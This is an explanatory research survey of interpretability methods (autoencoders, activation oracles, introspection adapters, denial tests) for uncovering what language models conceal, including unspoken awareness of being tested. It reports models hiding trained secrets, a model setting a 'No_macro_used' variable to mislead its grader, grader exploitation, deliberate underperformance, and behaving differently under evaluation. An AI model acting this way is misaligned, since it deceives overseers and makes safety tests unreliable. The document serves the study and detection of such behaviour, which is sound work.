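Black-box methods have practical limits too. User persona sampling requires writing part of the conversation in the model's format, which many commercial services do not allow. The auditors also knew what kind of secret to look for, and someone who has never suspected that a model has information about its user's gender has no reason to ask. An uncensored judge works for Tiananmen Square because other models can describe what happened there, but no outside model has information about the private goal of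 a newly trained model.

### Four tests on one denial

Suppose a user asks the female version of the gender model, "Just between us, what's my gender?", and it replies that it has no information about this. Four tests can help establish whether the model is unable or unwilling to answer.

One way to test whether a model believes a statement it denies is to remove its incentive to deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues make this test precise. Let $C$ be a context with a pressure that should make a model deny a statement $s$, and let $\tilde{C}$ be the same context with the smallest change that removes the pressure. If the model denies $s$ in $C$ but states it with high probability in $\tilde{C}$, and $\tilde{C}$ adds no competing incentive, they count the model as believing $s$ in $C$. They applied this to multiple-choice questions by keeping only those that a model answered the same way ten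 times out of ten, then adding a hint that favoured another answer.

The gender model's incentive comes from its training, so no change to the prompt can fully remove it. Making the model write as the user nearly removes it, because only the assistant makes denials in its training examples. The auditor then identified the gender 98% of the time, averaged over the female and male versions. Averaging over both matters because an ordinary model would also have to name some gender after "Yes, it's:" and would often be right by chance.

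**Changing the form of the question.** One of the 400 test questions asks which sex chromosomes the user has and allows only the answers A and B. It asks for nearly the same information as the original question but does not resemble the requests the model learned to refuse. Across all 400 questions, the model was about as accurate as the original Gemma was when its prompt stated the user's gender.

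An investigator could ask the model whether it knows the user's gender and calculate the self-report logit from the answer probabilities. The result would mean little without a control question about something the model has no way of knowing, such as the user's shoe size. Cywiński and colleagues do not report this test. Two of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* conceal the user's gender, but the median does not show how well the self-report logit did on those two.

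One test is whether the model uses the knowledge elsewhere. Another of the 400 questions asks how much iron the user should get each day. The correct option is more than 15 milligrams for the female version and about 8 for the male version. The question never mentions gender, but a model that didn't know the user's gender could only guess.

On this evidence, the gender model is unwilling rather than unable. But each of the tests can mislead.

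Removing a model's incentive to lie may also change what it believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their models to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaves normally when the prompt says the customer is on the free tier. On the enterprise tier, their probe separated the model's false denials from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. On the free tier, the AUROC was 0.75, and at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe also flagged only 2% of denials of the Bird Labs goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal on the free tier. Someone who switched the customer to the free tier to remove the pressure to lie might therefore get an honest denial and wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal on the enterprise tier.

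The form of a question can also change a model's answer when the model is concealing nothing. The models that Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned did much worse on yes-or-no questions about invented people than on open ones, although nobody had trained them to hide those facts. Conversely, a model that fails an open question but passes a multiple-choice one may just be recognizing an answer it can't recall. The failures cluster around questions resembling those the model learned to refuse, which is a stronger sign of unwillingness.

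The self-report logit can shift for reasons unrelated to the fact, as it did when researchers injected concepts. A model may also be biased towards "no" on every question about its own conduct, so a low value for one question is weak evidence. The logit is more useful for ranking many answers than for judging one.

A model that uses a fact elsewhere has the information, but may not be able to report it. For example, religion affected Claude's loan decisions, but Claude may have been unable to say so. This test therefore needs to be combined with one of the others.

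It can also be hard to find a use of the information that is separate from the refused question. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked models questions they usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation, and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) to make them give numbers. Linear probes could often predict these numbers from the activations for a harmless sentence about the occupation. To see whether the models used the information elsewhere, the researchers had them compare pairs of occupations and ranked the occupations from the answers. For some attributes, the probes' predictions correlated with these rankings at more than 0.7. But the models normally refused the comparisons as well, so this test also required a jailbreak. Most of these numbers also lack reliable true values, so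 the models may have been making them up consistently.

If a model fails every test that depends on its answers, it may be unable to report the fact, or nobody may have found the right question yet. User persona sampling revealed the word model's secret in only 7% of cases, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. The success rate rose notably when the researchers used such methods to ask for the word in another language.

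## Turning activations into words

A probe can only find a concept that someone has named and collected labelled examples of. For a state that a model does not report, both the name and the examples are usually missing. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian, for example, its developers had no reason to collect activations labelled "suspects that the user is really Russian". They got the idea from a method that puts activations into words without anyone specifying what to look for. Other methods answer questions about activations, or train a model to answer questions about itself. Each method uses something other than labelled examples of the concept for training, and many of its errors come from that substitute.

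### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) revealed the Russian suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which a single activation replaces one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, without the activation or the original text, and outputs a vector. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* calls this a round trip from activation to text and back. A description is good if the output vector is close to the original activation.

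Training therefore tries to reduce the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $V(h)$ is the verbalizer's description and $R$ is the reconstructor. The average covers activations from a large collection of text. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

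$$\text{share of variance recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the NLA recovers 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the study reached 60% to 80%.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because it picks its words partly at random, so the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through them. It generates several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

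Untrained copies fail at this task. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it was never trained to read an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore cut off ordinary texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this initial supervised training, the two models together recovered 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

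An NLA first learns from summaries in which Claude uses the text to guess what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of Claude's summaries persists to the end of training.

### Checking for hidden codes

The loss does not require a description to mean what it appears to mean. Two language models could develop a private code in which, say, the order of the paragraphs carries information. In some early runs without the supervised start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

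If the descriptions contained such a code, rewriting them without changing their meaning should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change only slightly lowered the share of variance explained, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory statements or shortening a description to two or three sentences did much more damage, but these rewrites also delete ordinary information, so they reveal little about whether the descriptions contain a code.

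An NLA could also cheat by text inversion, copying out the text so that the reconstructor can recompute the activation. The descriptions sometimes quote the text, but many training texts are longer than the 500 tokens allowed for a description, so the descriptions can't reproduce those texts in full.

Another check is to edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the reconstructor on the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two vectors to the target's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

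That vector might simply promote the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this objection. A hidden instruction told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice. However, the model's behaviour here depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

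### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text from many descriptions and check them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

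The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though false claims should not help to rebuild the activation. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the original. An NLA is meant to describe what a model suspects or intends, and there is no original to compare those claims with. The researchers therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and look for other evidence. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply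 in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language.

In another case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, without mentioning that a rigged calculator had just returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces which features affect an output confirmed that the model relied on its own earlier calculation, but did not test the interpretation about deception.

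### Information that reconstruction does not need

An NLA that recovers 70% of the variance in an activation may still omit the one fact an investigator cares about. Squared error gives the most weight to whatever contributes most to the activation. If a model's suspicion accounts for 0.5% of the variance, leaving it out of the description lowers the variance recovered by only about half a percentage point, so training only weakly rewards including it.

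In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood tested two publicly released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood asked the models survey questions with and without an influence, such as a user stating a preference. The NLAs described the activations from the last token of each influenced prompt. Sood then used a classifier based on the words in each description to try to predict which option the influence favoured, which answer the model gave, and whether the influence had changed that answer.

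On the survey questions, the descriptions revealed the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.980. They revealed the favoured option with an AUROC of at least 0.814 where Sood could measure it. The AUROC was only 0.577 to 0.601 for whether the answer had changed. A word-based classifier could miss a subtle statement in the descriptions, but the activations did contain more information about the change. In one comparison, a linear probe restricted to a single dimension reached 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the descriptions.

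Sood also tested, on descriptions from another set of questions, whether the reconstructor could use the missing fact. Adding a sentence that correctly said the user had swayed the model improved the reconstruction no more than adding its negation, so training would not reward the verbalizer for stating the fact. This explanation fits the low scores, though the descriptions from that set predicted changed answers fairly well (0.829 to 0.920). The set contains only 32 distinct claims, so a classifier could more easily exploit similar wording.

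Other information may have no good description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers for a behaviour, which some methods can detect in a model's activations even though the model may be unable to name them. An NLA might miss these too.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a language model to take an activation and, instead of describing it, write example texts that produce a similar one. Anyone can check the similarity by running the target model on the examples. On Qwen3.6-27B, this method reproduced new activations better than an NLA did and identified the concepts behind artificially added vectors about as well. An investigator still has to work out what the examples have in common, and running the target model doesn't check that interpretation.

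### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a question that the investigator chooses. In the version by Karvonen and colleagues, the question comes with placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

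The scaling makes both contributions equally long, so the same oracle can read activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations.

To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, and they know much more about a text than about how a model interprets it. The answers to all three kinds of training question therefore come from texts. Two kinds are about things like the label of a film review or the words around an activation. The third, which is closest to a question about an unreported state, is about a hidden instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate. Some of the activations for these questions come only from the conversation after the instruction, but the answer is still in a text that the target has processed.

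These training data are easy to produce, since any document can supply questions about its next words. Training the oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours of processor time. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, oracles did best with all three kinds of training data, and adding the word-prediction task usually helped even when the total number of examples stayed the same. Bauer and colleagues later improved the conversational data and fed activations from several layers to the oracle, but they expect the largest future gains to come from a better task that needs no labels.

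Developers have since applied oracles to much larger models. The research page of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, lists an August 2026 report called *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*. A model with a trillion parameters (weights) is about 14 times the size of Llama-3.3-70B.

With an oracle, investigators don't have to label examples of each new concept, but the oracle has to generalise from facts stated in texts to facts that a model never states. Its results on the secret word and the coded instruction show that this can work. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow topics such as risky financial advice, mixed with ordinary conversation, and gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on harmless prompts. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers identified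 the topic about as well as it did using a specialised method that needs separate tuning for each model.

Oracles also give confident wrong answers, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle they had trained about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. Their oracles' scores also moved by about 10% in either direction when they reworded a question, for example by asking whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern instead of why it had answered as it did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with a similar weakness by asking each either-or question twice, once with the options in each order, and averaging the results.

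### Oracles that learn to overlook a concept

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that oracles read a model worse after training on that model's own activations. The researchers used their copies of Qwen3-8B that play the word game, each with one of five secret words. They trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same standard questions for every oracle.

When the copies gave hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles from copies with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and oracles from copies with the same word only 35%. Counting close synonyms and associations as correct raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. The oracles differed less on copies that refused to discuss the word.

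The blind spot came from the oracle, not the model it was reading. The researchers trained one copy to hide both "leaf" and "moon". When reading this copy, the oracle from the "leaf" copy gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle from the "moon" copy did the reverse. A linear probe could still identify the missing word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but did not output it. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. Perhaps the oracle had learned to ignore something that was present in every training activation but never helped to answer a question.

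This study covers five words and one small model, but it bears on how auditors would use oracles. A persistent goal might be present in most of a model's activations, and an oracle trained on that model could learn to overlook it. Training the oracle on an earlier, trustworthy version would avoid the problem, if such a version exists. According to the MINT Research newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues found that oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model. They tested a worst case, a model that already fully showed its unwanted behaviour, and they leave open whether an oracle trained on an early version can audit a later one. Other methods may be less vulnerable, since an NLA that began as a copy of a model with a hidden objective still referred to that objective.

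### Training a model to report on itself

Instead of reading activations, researchers can try to improve the model's own answers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started with Llama-3.3-70B and fine-tuned hundreds of versions with known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or making errors only when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. If $M_i$ is a version, $A$ the adapter, $x$ a question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and $y$ the correct description, training minimises

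$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M_i + A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

In a second stage, the adapter answers questions on versions the researchers had held back. A language model scores the answers for accuracy, and further training makes accurate answers more likely than invented ones. Investigators can then attach the adapter to a new model derived from the same Llama model.

The adapter also worked on models unlike those in its training. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that researchers trained to have concerning behaviours and to deny them. An AI investigator with the adapter identified a model's behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. Another model had learned 52 behaviours to exploit errors in the system that graded it. The adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but never revealed the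 aim behind them.

These results show that whether a behaviour counts as reportable depends on how much help the model gets. On Qwen3-14B, adding a single learned vector at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as without it. A very small adapter at one layer did 69% as well as the full adapter. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out an ability the model already had. It is less clear what kind of failure the adapter corrects, because the AuditBench models had learned not to confess. The adapter may have overcome that learned refusal without giving them a new ability to describe themselves.

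An adapter is best suited to behaviours that fine-tuning has added. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of a fine-tuned model as $\theta_i = \theta_0 + \tau_i$, where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, and treats the adapter's task as describing the change that $\tau_i$ causes. A behaviour already present in $\theta_0$ is not part of that change. Shenoy and colleagues tested two such behaviours. The models never reported them without an adapter and reported them 8% and 10% of the time with one, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning had added the same behaviours later.

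Adapters also report behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones from their training set, and especially often when applied to the original model. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33.0% of its answers mentioned deliberate underperformance. The rate was 15.8% on comparable models without this behaviour, so a single answer mentioning it is weak evidence. Because an adapter describes a model's general habits, it can't show whether the model was hiding something in a particular conversation.

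### Free descriptions and leading questions

Suppose an NLA's description of an activation mentions that the user is Russian, and an oracle answers "yes" when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the NLA's description is stronger evidence. The question suggests an answer that the oracle could give without using the activation, while the NLA's verbalizer gets no such cue.

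The difference depends on how often each method produces this suspicion when the model doesn't have it. In the invented example below, an investigator initially estimates a 10% chance that the model has the suspicion.

| Result | How often, if the model has the suspicion | How often, if it does not | Chance of the suspicion after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description mentions Russian | 30% | 0.5% | 87% |
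| Description does not mention it | 70% | 99.5% | 7% |
| Oracle answers "yes" | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Oracle answers "no" | 10% | 60% | 2% |

With these numbers, an unprompted mention is far more convincing than a "yes" to a direct question. The question is better for ruling the suspicion out, because a description can cover only a few of the things an activation contains, so leaving something out is weak evidence that it is absent.

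Investigators have to check the assumed 0.5%, because some errors recur across descriptions. For example, descriptions of fine-tuned models often wrongly mention "book". In the Russian case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted references to other foreign languages and found almost none. Reading more descriptions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each description has a 0.5% chance of wrongly mentioning Russian, and the errors are independent, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of 50 descriptions will do so.

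### Compared with a reader of the full text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured their NLAs' progress with questions whose answers they knew, such as a user's occupation. They concede that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all the tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs with each other but not with an outside judge that reads the text. On one of the tests, a classification task, reinforcement learning raised the score for Opus 4.6 only from 83% to 86%, so the initial supervised training on text summaries accounts for most of the score.

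Karvonen and colleagues' oracle could detect from a single activation that a model was making something up, but they similarly concede that simple prompting did well at this too. *current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that researchers got little use out of oracles on the safety tasks they tried and found it very hard to judge how well the oracles worked.

An outside judge with the full text may draw conclusions that the target never drew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA's verbalizer is less able to do this because it receives only one activation, which is one argument for using NLAs. The verbalizer still seems to add some guesses, since its explanations include false but plausible details.

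An outside judge may also become less reliable as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations. Such a model's full text would omit steps that an NLA or an oracle might recover. Testing whether they do requires cases where the missing steps are known from another source.

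## Unspoken awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers judge whether a model is safe to release partly by how it behaves in tests. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will treat real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes how one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

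Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model search the chain of thought for remarks about tests, which misses any suspicion that the model does not write down. The UK AI Security Institute also asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations when asked, and the later Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so counting only those would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

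### Does suspicion change behaviour?

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it reduces such behaviour. If so, tests make models with this awareness look safer than they are. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models.

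A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may affect its behavior more than whether it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

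### Fifty tokens per transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs, which describe activations in words, to look for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6. One of their tests checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after it learns that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

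To measure how often this happens, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded whether each description referred to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of them also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's grades on 97%.

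The researchers applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and to transcripts from real use. Among 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. They took this 4% rate as the approximate noise level. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Spoken awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

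The 5% threshold is weakly supported because the 4% comes from only two of 50 transcripts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary programming work. Some results are much clearer. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the study, gives 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

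The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If a share $q$ of a transcript's tokens would produce a description that mentions a test, and the samples are independent, the chance of flagging the transcript is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

With $q$ at 0.08%, this is 4%, the same as the rate for Claude Code. With $q$ at 1%, it is 39%. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the 4% to 15% without any change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A result of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

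### Three manipulations in place of ground truth

Because nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, the researchers varied three things that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measurements changed as expected.

The first compared evaluations with real use and came out as expected, but the texts differed as well as the model's presumed beliefs. For instance, the grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model may recognise the style of a benchmark problem without concluding that someone is testing it, just as a student practising at home can recognise an exam question without sitting an exam.

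For the second manipulation, they steered the model with a vector that represents being tested. They computed it by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matched prompt that announced a test. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. This held even for two sets of exam questions on which the model never mentioned a test. They also reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit that had used only subtraction. On six of these, the model showed almost no awareness even before steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both measured and spoken awareness.

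If an NLA's descriptions mention tests after someone adds a test-related vector to the activations, this shows that the NLA can detect the vector, not that the model was suspicious beforehand. Subtracting the vector is more informative, because the results suggest that the original descriptions depended on something the model itself had computed.

For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. In one chemistry problem, the user originally asks the model to identify an unknown compound from four lettered options. In the new version, the user has just made the compound in a lab and wants help working out which of four it is. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise. The rewriting removes both the exam format and the reason for suspicion, so this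 manipulation cannot distinguish recognising a format from suspecting a test.

Together, these results make it likely that the NLA detects something related to evaluation awareness, but they do not establish that it finds anything a reader of the transcript would miss. An outside judge could probably also tell benchmark problems from real requests, and would presumably rate the rewritten prompts as more realistic. Comparing the NLA with such a judge would help, though the judge would be estimating how much the text resembles a test rather than whether Opus 4.6 had noticed.

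### The blackmail test

On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had stated. This is partly due to sampling, since the responses ran to thousands of tokens and remarks about a test made up only a small part. If 20 tokens in a 4,000-token response would reveal the suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens has only a 22% chance of including at least one of them.

Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because even the descriptions of tokens just before or after the model wrote about its suspicion did not mention a test. The activations there may represent the suspicion too weakly for the NLA to include it, or at a layer that the NLA does not read. A model may therefore have suspected a test even if its transcript shows no measured awareness.

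### Models trained to behave differently in tests

Another approach is to train a model to do something visible when it recognises a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (ICML 2026 workshop), Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write more type hints in tests than in real use. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The training method came from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua also found evidence of unspoken awareness.

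Montoya and colleagues had the models regenerate parts of their reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. A model based on Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in others. For a smaller model based on Qwen3.5, the gap was 65.3 points. Checking the reasoning for remarks about tests would therefore have missed this difference in behaviour.

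The researchers also trained linear probes to distinguish tests from real use, using material unrelated to programming. On the programming responses from which the researchers had removed spoken awareness of being tested, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen. Because the training material included no programming tasks, the probes could not have relied on type hints.

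This is good evidence that behaviour can depend on the test context without any written reasoning about it, but weaker evidence of an unspoken belief, because training may have linked type hints directly to certain features of the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* addresses this by separating a direction for recognising the situation from one for choosing the behaviour. Steering a trained model along the recognition direction made it behave more as it would in a test, without a proportional increase in remarks about tests.

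### Format or suspicion?

Models without this training also distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this with probes in 15 models and found that it grows with model size. Heidari and colleagues built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, these probes separated real conversations from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested, though at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness.

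The difference between those two results may not reflect hidden awareness, because the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models, even the best correlation was lower than what random directions gave. The probes may be detecting something other than suspicion. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested this by varying the format and genre of prompts separately from their purpose. Its probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

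*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a label for each prompt instead of each dataset. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that put § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most talk of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol. When the prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset.

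The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using methods built on the original Qwen model. The table gives the AUROC of each method's best version, using activations from just before the model began to reason. The Jacobian lens measures how ready a model is to say particular words, in this case words about tests or real use. WildChat contains real conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets are for studying evaluation awareness.

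| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

No method worked on all four datasets, and on Triggers none did clearly better than chance. The scores in the table are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried ten probes and 22 versions of the lens. The BBH scores are weak evidence, since the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol there with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe built from 16 contrasting pairs, like the one Heidari and colleagues used, had a median of 0.485.

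The symbol is an imperfect label, though. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test but in only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests, even though the original Qwen model sometimes said it suspected a test when given those requests. The trained model had mostly learned to produce the symbol for prompts that look like exam questions. A probe that correctly detected suspicion about a user's motives would therefore score poorly against this label.

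### Asking the model afterwards

The obvious alternative is to show the model the finished transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work but give two reasons to prefer NLAs.

A follow-up question can prompt new inferences. The model can reread the whole transcript, combine clues that it had not connected while answering, and conclude only then that it was in a test. The institute's 45.5% for Opus 4.6 is therefore hard to interpret, because it may partly measure how well the model detects tests when someone tells it to look for them. An NLA has less opportunity to make new inferences, although it also adds some guesses.

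The other reason is that the model may lie. An investigator who worries that a model behaves well only in tests can hardly rely on it to admit that it recognised one. Training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation, so it may reveal what the model would deny. In the institute's results, though, asking the model revealed far more awareness than its spontaneous remarks did. When asked, Opus 4.6 often said that it had been in a test, even though it had not brought this up itself.

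Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not compare NLAs with a follow-up question on the same transcripts, and no other published study seems to have done so. The model that writes § would allow this comparison because it provides a label for each prompt, but its creators tested only methods that read activations. For a fair comparison, researchers would also need to include the self-report logit and ask the model about real conversations, to find out how often it wrongly calls them tests. Aranguri, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, has proposed using output probabilities to monitor awareness that a model does not state.

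### Unspoken reasoning about graders

During training, a model may also think about whatever is scoring its work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Its written output did not explain why. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

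The script shows that the model broke the rule and denied it, so a careful reader could have caught this without an NLA. The NLA's descriptions add a motive, which is harder to check. Opus 4.6 also never mentioned the reward for even numbers, but in that experiment the researchers could test the motive by editing the descriptions.

Later models seem to reason this way fairly often. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the June 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In programming tasks that gave the model good opportunities to trick the grader, the model was aware of being graded in about 24% of training episodes but almost never said so. In 6%, it was actively trying to exploit the grader. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by hedging and making a show of transparency, but not the code itself.

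### Recent system cards

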